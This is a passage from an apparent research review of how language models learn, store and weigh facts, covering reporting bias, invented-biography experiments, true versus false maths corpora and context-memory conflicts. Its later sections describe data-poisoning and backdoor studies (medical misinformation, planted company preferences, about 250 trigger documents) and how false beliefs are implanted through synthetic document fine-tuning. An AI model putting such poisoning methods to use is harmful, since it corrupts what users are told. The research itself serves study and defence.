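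In 2020, Shwartz and Choi found that language models overestimated how often rare events happen. *The World of an Octopus* (2021), by Paik and colleagues, tested models on colours and collected human judgments of the usual colours of 521 objects. Writers are less likely to mention the colour of objects with only one typical colour. When they do mention it, the colour is often an unusual one. For example, "green banana" is more common in books than "yellow banana". The models of the time did about as well as a program that picked the colour most often written before the object's name.

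Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the colour test on much larger models. For objects with one typical colour, counts from Google Books gave the right answer 43.9 percent of the time. The largest GPT-3 model was right 82.3 percent of the time and Google's PaLM 80.8 percent, when given five worked examples. As models grew, their answers came to agree more with people than with the counts.

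To explain how more training on biased text could remove the bias, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues suggest that larger models may make better use of words such as "most", which writers are less likely to use when describing an unusual colour. They didn't test this, but it would fit the earlier point that a model can learn different claims for different kinds of text. A sentence about a green banana doesn't assert that most bananas are green, and a model that picks up on the difference can answer correctly even though its training text mentions green bananas most often. The worked examples also helped a lot. PaLM got only 53 percent without them, so it had learned more about colours than its answers to bare questions showed.

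Reporting bias has lasted longer in models that handle pictures. Kamath and colleagues estimated that only about 0.1 percent of the captions in LAION, a huge collection of images and captions from the web, describe where one thing is relative to another, and about 0.1 percent mention what is absent. OpenCLIP models trained on these captions chose the right caption with a "not" in it about 12 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Making the models larger barely helped. OpenAI's o1, the best of the closed 2024 models they tested, reached 65 percent, compared with an estimated 100 percent for people.

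The captions lack this information because nobody asked the caption writers to include it. When Kamath and colleagues had people describe 100 photographs using the neutral instructions from an older dataset, only 2 percent of the captions contained a genuine negation, compared with 52 percent when the instructions asked for negations.

So newer models can overcome reporting bias in at least one simple case, but size alone hasn't always been enough. No one seems to have published a repeat of the colour test on the text models of 2025 and 2026, which are much more capable than PaLM.

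### Popular falsehoods

Writers sincerely repeat myths, though they don't usually claim that most bananas are green. *TruthfulQA* (Lin and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of whether models repeat myths too. It asks questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. A question of this type might ask what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, where the popular answer is arthritis. The questions require no specialist knowledge, and each has a source that supports the correct answer.

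In the first result, larger models gave correct answers less often than smaller ones. This makes sense if training pushes the probability of an answer towards its share of the text. Suppose 70 percent of the passages that answer a question repeat a myth. A small model may not have learned the pattern well enough to reproduce it, while a larger one repeats the myth closer to 70 percent of the time and so looks less truthful. *TruthfulQA* calls such errors imitative falsehoods and predicts that making models larger is unlikely to fix them on its own. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, also classifies the result as unwanted imitation.

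It's unclear whether that trend has continued. Post-training may have changed how chatbots answer these questions, and the questions have been public since 2021, so they may well appear in training data. A high score from a current chatbot therefore wouldn't show that size had reversed the trend. Testing that would require comparing base models of several sizes, trained on the same corpus with the questions removed. The colour test is a reason not to assume that the trend will continue, since early models had also seemed likely to keep copying the text there.

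### Learning that words go together without learning the fact

A model that has seen a fact stated many times may also answer correctly without much understanding of it. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, separated the two by inventing countries, their capitals, and an animal each capital is famous for. They fine-tuned models on one of two kinds of text. The first stated each fact directly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton."

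The second kind never did. With real names substituted for clarity, a passage would say that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and then that the capital of France is green. The colours held only within a single passage, and all three cities appeared alongside France, so counting words wouldn't favour Paris. To predict "green", the model has to connect France with Paris and look up the colour of Paris.

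After training on direct statements, Llama 3 8B strongly preferred the right capital to a wrong one. But adding "not" to the prompt, as in "The capital city of Andoria is not", barely changed the probability it gave the right capital. It had learned which words appear together but very little about what the sentence asserted. The other tests showed a similar gap.

| Task | Accuracy after direct statements | Accuracy after indirect passages |
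|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Question in reverse (which city is famous for its lion?) | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparison using common sense | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two facts combined (which animal is Andoria's capital famous for?) | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The two models would have looked the same to someone who asked only the simple question. Most of the frequency studies use similarly simple questions, so their accuracy figures provide little information about how deeply a model believes a fact.

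Zhang and colleagues found that the two kinds of learning also depended on different layers. When they undid fine-tuning's changes to the middle layers, the model trained on direct statements could no longer answer simple questions. The knowledge it could use for reasoning depended on the lowest third of the layers. They then reset the upper two thirds and trained on the same direct statements again, which raised accuracy on the two-fact questions from 38.8 to 51.2 percent. Apparently, the changes in the upper layers had been enough to predict the training text, so training had put little pressure on the model to learn the fact itself.

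The indirect passages helped with real facts too, though less. On questions that combined recent facts from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B scored 74.6 percent after training on indirect passages and 61.3 percent after training on direct statements. All of these experiments fine-tuned models on a small set of facts. In pretraining data, common facts appear in far more varied forms, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this variety may be why pretraining works as well as it does.

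### What a count mixes together

That suggestion points to the main weakness of counting facts in a real corpus, which is that common facts differ from rare ones in more than frequency. They tend to be more important, so they appear in textbooks, quizzes and encyclopedias as well as in passing mentions. People state them in more ways. Many are also older and have had more time to accumulate documents, whereas a fact that changed last year appears in few documents and the version it replaced appears in many. Any of these differences could help a model learn a fact, and a correlation between the count and the model's answers doesn't show which of them did.

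The retraining experiment doesn't solve this problem either, because deleting every document about a fact removes all its wordings and sources together. The experiment can't show whether a hundred copies of one sentence teach a model as much as a hundred different sentences.

A count of documents that mention two names also includes documents that deny a connection between them, or that mention it in a novel. Most of these studies count support for true answers, so they don't test whether enough text can teach a falsehood equally well. Kang and Choi come closest to testing this, but a document that mentions both Bell Labs and Google needn't claim that Google owns Bell Labs. To separate these influences, researchers have to invent the facts and choose how often, and in how many wordings, the training text states them.

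## Models trained from scratch on invented biographies

Invented people give researchers that control. A program makes up a name, picks a birth date, a home town and an employer at random, and writes them into a short biography. A new model then trains on many thousands of these biographies, often with no other text. It can't have read about the people before, because they don't exist. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) point out in *How do language models learn facts?* that facts picked at random can't be worked out from one another, so a model that reliably answers correctly must have remembered them.

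### One wording or several

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) introduced the method in Part 3.1 of their series *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and the employer's city. A program chose each attribute independently, except the employer's city, which depends on the employer. Each biography had six sentences, one per attribute, and the program picked each sentence from about 50 templates.

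The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked it the same questions about the other half. Fine-tuning taught the model the question format, but the answers for the second half could come only from the biographies.

In the basic version, each person had one biography, with its sentences always in the same order. The model memorised these texts almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99 percent of the time, but answered only 9.7 percent of the questions about the second half. The paper's abstract rounds this down to 0 percent, which slightly understates the result, since the model got a third of the birth dates right. These always came straight after the name. For employers' cities, though, always answering "New York" would be right 13.7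 percent of the time. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes through the biographies, also failed.

The results changed when Allen-Zhu and Li varied the text.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, worded differently but in the standard order | 41% |
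| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

The model and training settings stayed the same, so each fact appeared about equally often in every version. A model learns much less from many copies of one text than from the same number of varied texts. This answers the question that corpus counts left open, at least for small models trained on nothing else. Changing the order also helped more than changing the words.

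### Where the model stores the fact

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes. They froze the trained model, ran it on the biographies, and trained a simple classifier to predict all six attributes from the model's activations just before each attribute appeared. In the basic version, the classifier predicted the employer correctly almost 100 percent of the time at the word right before the employer's name, but only about 2 percent of the time at earlier positions.

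So the model had linked the employer to everything before it, learning something like "the person with this name, born on this date, who studied this subject at this university, works at Meta". A question gives only the name, which isn't enough for the model to recall the employer. After training on five varied biographies, the classifier could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the model had read any of them. The accuracy of a second probe, in which the model saw only a name, closely matched the model's accuracy on the questions. When the order changes from one biography to the next, only the name always comes before the employer, which probably explains why shuffling helps so much.

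Varied text about some people also helps a model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied biographies each. The original people still had one shuffled biography each, and the fine-tuning questions covered only the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. Apparently, training on the celebrities' biographies led the model to attach facts to names for everyone. Real corpora describe many famous people in varied wording, so a real model may be able to use a fact about an obscure person that it has seen in only one wording.

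Another remedy was to mix the questions into the training data from the start rather than save them for fine-tuning. A model trained this way correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about people it had seen only in biographies, even with one biography each. It first picked up facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to studying to pass a test. Four fifths of the training entries were questions, far more than in a web corpus.

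They recommend adding some questions and answers during pretraining, and having a small model rewrite important but rare documents in several ways. Developers now do both. Olmo 3's midtraining stage is weighted towards question answering, and *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot rephrased its training text so that a fact would appear several times in different sentences.

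Allen-Zhu and Li also conclude that fine-tuning may never teach a model to answer questions about facts it memorised word for word. This conclusion is probably too strong for models that already know a language. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) drilled pretrained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on invented pairs of names joined by a meaningless symbol, which might stand for "is the child of". They then briefly fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs.

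One pass of fine-tuning on 50 pairs, all with the same question wording, raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36 to 76 percent. Fine-tuning worked better after more drilling. These models had presumably learned to attach facts to names during pretraining, and the answer always came right after the name and the symbol, much as the birth date did in the biographies.

*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) found that models took longer to learn a fact when it appeared in more templates. The paper trained tiny models on 100 abstract facts, placing each fact in between one and nine of ten possible templates. With short training, a moderate number of templates worked best. With long training, models that had seen many templates overtook the others on unfamiliar templates. For some kinds of template, models that had seen very few never learned to recall facts in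 a new one, however long they trained.

### Using a fact after learning it

Answering a direct question about a fact is easier for a model than reasoning from it. In Part 3.2 of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) took a model that could state almost everyone's birth date and subject of study, and fine-tuned it on questions that require one more step, such as whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, the model answered that question correctly 75.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 94.2 percent when it had learned to write down the month before answering.

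Comparisons were harder. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of the 100 subjects of study an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked which of two people had studied the luckier subject. The model did barely better than chance after training on 50,000 people. When it wrote down both subjects first, it was right 99.6 percent of the time. Including examples with the subjects written down in training didn't help when the model had to answer directly.

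The model failed almost completely at searching in reverse. Given all six of a person's attributes, it couldn't give even their first name unless the training text had put some of the attributes before the name. GPT-4 had similar trouble in 2023 with *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it could produce the next one 65.9 percent of the time but the previous one only 0.8 percent of the time.

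In terms of belief depth, these facts lacked generality. The results also suggest that reasoning in writing should help models, and newer ones do this routinely. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested how much difference it makes in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them reversed.

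GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but couldn't recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. When questions were reversed, models had no special difficulty recognising the right answer in a list, so they had stored the fact even when they couldn't produce it.

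In the strongest models Calderon and colleagues tested, storage rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. Some of the errors on rare facts in the frequency studies may therefore involve facts the model has stored but can't recall when asked.

### Weighing a text against memory

A prompt may also contradict what a model learned in training. Whether the model should rely on the prompt or its training depends on how well it learned the fact. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, investigated which properties of a corpus teach a model to choose sensibly between the two. They trained an 8-layer model on biographies of 50,000 invented people with four attributes each, and kept another 50,000 people for testing. The test sentences were worded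 differently from the training biographies, so the model couldn't succeed by matching text.

They tested the model throughout training in three ways:

- Recall: the share of attributes it gets right for people it trained on, with no biography in the prompt.
- Use of context: the share it gets right for people it has never seen, when the prompt contains a biography of that person and of two others.
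- Conflict: what it answers about people it trained on when the prompt gives random wrong values.

In the conflict test, suppose v is the value from training and v′ is the wrong value in the prompt. Then

preference for memory = share of answers equal to v

preference for text = share of answers equal to v′

The two needn't add up to 1, because the model can also give some other answer.

The simplest corpus stated each fact once per document. A model trained on it learned to recall facts but never learned to use a biography in the prompt. Kim and colleagues then built documents with two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in random order. The model can predict a fact only from memory the first time it appears in such a document, but can also copy it from the earlier paragraph the second time, so training rewards both recall and copying.

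The model did learn both, and it learned copying first. However, it now relied too much on the text. When the prompt conflicted with what the model had learned in training, it consistently followed the prompt, even though it gave the correct value an average probability of 0.998 when the prompt contained no biography.

Next, they made some documents contradict themselves by replacing values in the earlier paragraph with random ones, at a rate of 1, 5 or 10 percent, and leaving the later paragraph correct. Even at 1 percent, copying from the earlier paragraph gives the correct value only about 99 percent of the time, and a well-trained model's recall can be slightly more accurate. As the model's recall improved, it switched from copying the earlier paragraph to relying on its memory.

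But the model relied on memory even when memory couldn't help. By the end of training with 1 percent contradictions, it could answer only 31.5 percent of questions about people who weren't in its training data but whose biographies were in the prompt. Its attention had moved from the biography to the person's name. Kim and colleagues suggest that the copying skill faded because training no longer required it much. Zucchet and colleagues had seen a related problem in their biography models, which began giving confident wrong answers about unknown people at the same time as they learned facts about known ones.

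Making some people much more common than others fixed this. In the skewed version, a person's frequency was proportional to 1/r, where r is their rank, so the tenth most common person appeared a tenth as often as the most common one. With 50,000 people, the top 5 percent get about 74 percent of the mentions, and the less common half get about 6 percent. This table gives the model's accuracy at the end of training on unfamiliar people whose biographies are in the prompt.

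| Contradictions | Everyone equally common | Skewed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

The model never saw the rare people often enough to memorise them well, so it still had to rely on the text for their details. When the text conflicted with its memory, it learned to answer from memory about the most common people and from the text about the rarest, sometimes even when it could have recalled the rare person's details correctly. Skewed frequency without contradictions in the training data didn't produce this pattern, and the model mostly followed the text regardless of how confident its recall was. A much steeper skew also failed to produce it, because most people then appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them at all.

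Cleaning and balancing a corpus could therefore do harm, because repetition, contradictions and uneven coverage are the model's only evidence about when to rely on a text rather than its memory. Removing all repetition within documents would leave the model with little practice in using a text. Keeping the repetition but removing every contradiction would teach it to rely on any text it was given. Making every subject equally common would give it less practice with unfamiliar ones.

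Kim and colleagues warn against removing duplicates too aggressively, though they didn't test this by cleaning a real web corpus. Developers mostly remove copies that appear in different documents, while the useful repetition here is restatement within one document, so the warning may apply more to filters that reject repetitive pages, like the one in Olmo 3's pipeline. The results don't favour leaving errors in freely either, since 5 or 10 percent contradictions did more damage than 1 percent.

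### From toy models to real ones

To see whether real models develop in the same way, Kim and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining. They tested recall with the capitals of real countries and the use of context with invented countries. To create conflicts between the two, they put wrong capitals for real countries in the prompt. Again, the models learned to use the prompt first and to recall facts later. When the prompt conflicted with memory, the models at first followed the prompt and then shifted towards memory, with larger models shifting further. OLMo-7B developed similarly.

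The similarity is encouraging, but nobody varied Pythia's training data, so the check can't show that repetition, contradictions and skewed frequency caused the shift. Facts about capitals are also among the most common in any corpus, so the test provides little evidence of how real models handle conflicting claims about rare facts.

Post-training can reverse the balance between memory and prompt. At the end of pretraining, the largest Pythia model that Kim and colleagues tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, answered from memory in 86.8 percent of conflicts and from the prompt in 5.3 percent. After fine-tuning on examples of following instructions, it answered from memory in 18.3 percent and from the prompt in 77.7 percent. In the toy model, 500 more training steps on text about 1,000 people could shift the balance either way, depending on whether the text contained contradictions. Kim and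 colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately train a model to rely more on its memory if it will search the open web, and more on the text it reads if it will use a well-kept legal or medical database.

Experiments on real text also suggest that training with helpful context makes a model depend on it. For *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, law, economics and psychology. Eight documents preceded each question, and none, four or all eight came from the question's field. Models trained with more documents from the question's field did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or the documents supported a wrong answer. The toy model trained on consistent, repeated biographies had the same weakness when its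 context conflicted with what it had learned.

The biggest difference from real pretraining is that the toy models have only the biographies to learn. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web pages. Although the biographies already had varied wording and shuffled sentences, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them when they made up 25 percent or less of the text. At 20 percent, it had still learned almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. A 410-million-parameter model, trained on four times as many people, had near-zero accuracy when biographies made up 30 percent of the text and 80 percent accuracy when they made up 40 percent.

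Gu, Lyu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model can reduce its loss more by using its capacity for general patterns in web text than by storing birthdays, so it doesn't store them until they make up a large enough share of the training data. For larger models, a smaller share is enough. Writing the facts more compactly, so that each one appeared more often in the same amount of text, also helped. Varied wording therefore makes a stored fact easier to use, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will store the fact.

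The biographies also leave out most of what makes real text misleading. They have no authors, dates or disclaimers, and everything in them is true except the contradictions that Kim and colleagues added. Those contradictions were random, so no single wrong value appeared often, whereas real text often repeats the same mistake, as the eight copies of the news agency report did.

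## Models trained from scratch on true and false answers mixed together

A mistake that many documents repeat may affect a model quite differently from the random contradictions in the biographies. Krestnikov (2026) compared the two cases, first in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* and then in a heavily revised version, by training small models on maths problems with both right and wrong solutions. A program can check every maths solution and list the wrong answers that a given kind of mistake would produce.

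### Each problem solved twice

The main corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, solving equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing marked which was which. One problem asks for the simplest form of 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands this to 6x + 15 − 4x and arrives at 2x + 15. Krestnikov made separate versions of the corpus with two kinds of wrong solution:

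- Random errors follow no common rule. The program makes one plausible slip somewhere in the solution, such as writing 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11.
- Coherent errors all follow one false rule for each type of problem. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the first step gives 6x + 5 − 4x and the answer is 2x + 5. Every problem of that type goes wrong in the same way.

Krestnikov trained models of four sizes, from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, with four runs per size. The models had no other text to learn from, so any preference for the correct answers had to come from the solutions themselves.

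### Counting every wrong answer

The main measure is the correct answer's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false))

The sum includes every wrong answer the program could have written for that problem. Each problem appears once with the correct answer and once with some wrong answer, so a model that only matches frequencies gives half of the probability to the correct answer and half to all the wrong ones together. It scores exactly 0.5, no matter how it divides the second half. A score above 0.5 therefore means that the model favours the correct answer more than frequency can explain.

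Researchers more often use a pairwise test, which compares the correct answer with a single wrong one. Suppose a model matches the frequencies in its training data, giving a probability of 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.1 to each of five wrong answers. The correct answer is more probable in every comparison, so the model scores 100 percent despite having no preference for correct answers beyond their frequency. A model that gave the correct answer only 0.3 and each wrong answer 0.14 would also score 100 percent.

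Krestnikov's models show how much this matters in practice. These are the results for random errors.

| Parameters | Correct answer's share | Pairwise comparisons won by the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 72% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87% |

The 12-million-parameter model looks strongly truthful on the pairwise test, but it assigned less than a third of the probability to the correct answer. Only the largest model assigned it more than half. Even for that model, comparing the correct answer with just one sampled error raises the correct answer's share to 77.6 percent, which triples its apparent margin above 50 percent from 9 points to almost 28.

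The smaller models were bad at maths, and a model that can't work out an answer spreads its probability over many wrong ones, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems with no errors, the smallest gave the correct answer only 64.1 percent of the probability, compared with 99.7 percent for the largest. A slight preference in the small models could therefore have gone unnoticed.

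The preference appeared at a smaller model size on a second corpus, in which each problem came with either a right solution or a wrong one but not both. The share was already 57.6 percent at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4 percent at 86 million. The size at which the preference appears thus depends on the corpus, but the advantage at 86 million parameters was about nine points on both.

Models of every size showed no preference for the correct answer over coherent errors. The correct answer's share on the main corpus ranged from 43.5 to 48.8 percent. Part of the shortfall below 50 percent arose because the false rules tended to produce slightly shorter answers. On problems where both answers were equally long, the share ranged from 46.7 to 49.3 percent.

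### Scattered errors lose even without a preference

A user usually sees one answer, not a set of probabilities. If a model always gives its most probable answer, the correct answer has an advantage over random errors, because several wrong answers share half of the probability while the correct answer has the other half to itself. The same effect helps the two independent reporters in the earlier example.

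Krestnikov had the models write out solutions to 500 problems, choosing the most probable token at each step. The largest model got 52.8 percent right after training on random errors and 35.5 percent after training on coherent ones. For the smallest model, the figures were 31.1 and 20.8 percent. These gaps probably reflect both effects, though below 86 million parameters they may arise mostly because random errors are spread over different wrong answers.

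Frequency mattered a great deal when the errors were coherent. The smallest model preferred the false answer in 72 percent of comparisons when 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rules, and in 90 percent when 80 percent did. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer. Random errors had less effect than expected from their frequency. With four random wrong solutions for every correct one, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct answer a 20 percent share, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1 percent.

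### What Krestnikov withdrew

The first version explained the results through compression. A model that predicts text well has, in effect, found a short description of it. The rules of algebra are short, but a model has to memorise random errors one by one. A false rule can be as short as a true one, so coherent errors can be just as easy to compress. On this account, the preference for truth should grow as the description of the false system gets longer.

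Krestnikov tested the prediction by replacing the single false rule for each type of problem with several, and choosing among them at random. The correct answer won 46.6 percent of pairwise comparisons when there was one false rule and 88.3 percent when there were ten. But ten rules also produce up to ten different wrong answers to each problem, so the pairwise score would have risen anyway. When Krestnikov counted all the wrong answers, the correct answer's share fell from 47.9 to 38.7 percent.

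The revised version withdraws the claims that the preference for truth grows with the length of the description and that it appears in models of every size. It also withdraws the claim that models did worse than chance on coherent errors, because that result came from the difference in length. Compression could still explain the difference between random and coherent errors, but the experiments don't measure compression.

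### Errors a model can predict

A further experiment points to a different explanation, which is that an error loses ground when the model can't predict which wrong answer will appear. The false answer to a multiplication problem was

false answer = a · b + T[s]

where T is a fixed table of ten offsets and s says which one to use. In the easiest version, s is the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem. For 17 × 4, the digit 7 might select an offset of +3, giving 71 instead of 68. A model can learn this pattern. Krestnikov made it harder by adding up the last digits of two or three numbers. Another version combined all the numbers in the problem to choose from a larger set of offsets, and no model learned it.

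This experiment used larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on new problems. The table gives the correct answer's share of the probability, where 50 percent again means no preference.

| How the program chose the wrong answer | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a pattern no model learned | 54.8% | 54.6% |
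| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% | not tested |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% | not tested |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By one false rule throughout | 49.9% | 49.3% |

The correct answer had an advantage only when the model couldn't predict the error. That fits the idea that models filter out unpredictable text rather than false text.

A share of 43 percent doesn't show that the model believed the false answers. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer held 65.1 percent of the probability when compared with just the false answer that the pattern selected. The low overall share might instead mean that the model was less sure of the correct answer. Krestnikov couldn't rule this out because the versions didn't use exactly the same problems.

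The preference for truth also did not appear to grow with size in the larger models. Against unpredictable errors, it stayed between about three and seven points in models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. It may also depend on the model's design, since a 413-million-parameter model with an older design scored only 51.2 percent against random errors. All of these models are far smaller than the ones behind current chatbots.

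Coherent errors did better in some experiments than in others. In one, which built its single false rule differently, the correct answer had a share of 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov doesn't know which property of the rule made the difference. In another, Krestnikov added steps that checked the coherent solutions against other kinds of problem. The correct answer then won 70.9 percent of comparisons in the smallest model, up from 47.2 percent. This is only a pairwise result, so it may overstate the change. But it raises the possibility that models favour a consistent falsehood less when other text in the corpus exposes it, which seldom happens to a short false rule in a closed set of maths problems.

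### The same test on Wikipedia

Krestnikov also tried the comparison on real text by replacing names, dates and numbers in Wikipedia paragraphs. In the coherent version, each had a single replacement throughout the corpus. In the random version, the replacement changed from place to place. Half of the paragraphs stayed true.

Models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters preferred the true paragraph to the coherent false one in 45.9 to 48.7 percent of comparisons, so they did not favor the truth over consistent replacements in ordinary prose either. With random replacements, they picked the true paragraph about 70 percent of the time, but this figure does not measure preference. A typical paragraph had eight places to fill and so a huge number of possible false versions, and a model that only matched frequencies would have picked the true paragraph in nearly every comparison.

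Krestnikov then tried paragraphs with a single replacement, where the alternatives could be counted, but there were still about 2,800 of them. Even an 86-million-parameter model trained only on true paragraphs gave the right name a probability of just 5.6 percent, so the measure was useless at this scale. The finding about coherent errors therefore extends to real text, but the evidence for the one about random errors still comes only from maths.

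### A small amount of medical misinformation

In most of Krestnikov's corpora, half the solutions were wrong. Alber, Yang and colleagues used much less false text in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*. Data poisoning means placing false or harmful text in training data to change a model.

The researchers used AI to write 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours, as the technology news site Futurism reported in *Poison the AI Well*. They inserted misinformation into the Pile, an open corpus used to train GPT-J that includes medical research from PubMed. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 percent.

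This result may be less surprising than the false text's share of the whole corpus suggests. The relevant share for a claim about vaccines is how much of the text on vaccines supports it. If a hundredth of a percent of the corpus, or ten million tokens, dealt with vaccines, one million false tokens would be a tenth of that text. The false articles presumably also supported similar conclusions, so they would have been closer to coherent errors than to random ones.

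Harmful answers alone don't show how deeply the model believed the misinformation. When Tian and Rizoiu added false statements in later training, direct answers about those statements changed far more than decisions that depended on them.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, probably because these tests cover medicine broadly and few questions touch the poisoned claims. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that benchmark scores alone can't establish a medical model's clinical value, partly because public exam questions may have leaked into the training data.

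Alber and colleagues had more success with a screen that compares a model's medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between entities such as drugs and diseases. Artsi and colleagues report that the screen caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, and that about four in five of the passages it flagged were harmful. The screen works because it uses evidence from outside the training corpus. However, it doesn't change the model's beliefs, and it is only as complete and current as the database.

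### Planted preferences and what survives post-training

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested similarly small amounts of text on models of several sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained the models on web text from Olmo 3's corpus and added passages that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, which made up 0.001 to 0.1 percent of the tokens. They then tested each model on 20 new statements per pair of companies, checking whether it assigned each statement a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped.

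The base models shifted towards the favoured company, especially with more poisoned text, and the shift was roughly similar at every model size. Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on ordinary assistant conversations that contained no poisoned text. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift, but the two largest kept less than 15 percent. Post-training may therefore weaken planted opinions more in larger models, although even the largest, at 1.3 billion parameters, is still small. A preference between two companies also isn't a factual belief, since many of the reasons given for it, such as comfort or innovation, have no agreed true answer that the model could return to.

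### Why 250 documents don't make a false belief

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that larger training corpora did not dilute the effect of poisoned documents in one kind of attack. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents in which an unusual trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. A hundred such documents were too few, but about 250 were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish after the phrase, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

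This is compatible with the rule that a model's probabilities follow each answer's share of the text. Hardly any other document contains the trigger phrase, so gibberish makes up nearly all the text that follows it, however large the corpus grows. A false claim about vaccines is different because many other documents also discuss vaccines. If 750 documents give the true answer, 250 false ones make up a quarter of the total, but if 24,750 do, the same 250 make up only 1 percent.

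Souly and colleagues didn't test factual beliefs, so we can infer little from their number about how many documents it would take to change one. Anthropic, which took part in the research, also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. In studies that added false claims in later training, the share of false text has mattered. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that models switched to the false answer more often as that share rose.

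Obscure facts are probably the easiest to falsify because few documents state the true version. If only ten documents in a corpus mention a minor official's career, 250 false ones would outnumber them 25 to 1, provided the false ones survived the removal of duplicates. Krestnikov's results suggest that if those 250 documents contradicted each other, they would mostly split their support, and the true account would have a fair chance of remaining the most probable answer. If they all repeated one story, as coordinated news coverage might, that story would keep all of its support, and nothing in these experiments reliably filtered out a false account of that kind.

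## Further training on false claims, with and without warnings

Krestnikov's small models had no earlier knowledge for a false rule to replace. A released model has already learned something about most subjects, and developers keep training such models on newer text. Researchers can train a released model further on a claim it has good reason to reject, then test what it believes. They can also put a warning at the top of every training document and see whether it makes a difference.

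### Building a world in which the claim is true

Most of these experiments use synthetic document fine-tuning, in a form that Wang and colleagues described in April 2025. It works like this:

1. The researchers write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background and consequences. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description may have to explain why a year is still the same length.
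2. A language model turns the description into a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, the language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, plans particular documents of each kind, and writes several versions of each.
4. The language model criticises and revises every document.
5. The researchers fine-tune a second model on the documents.

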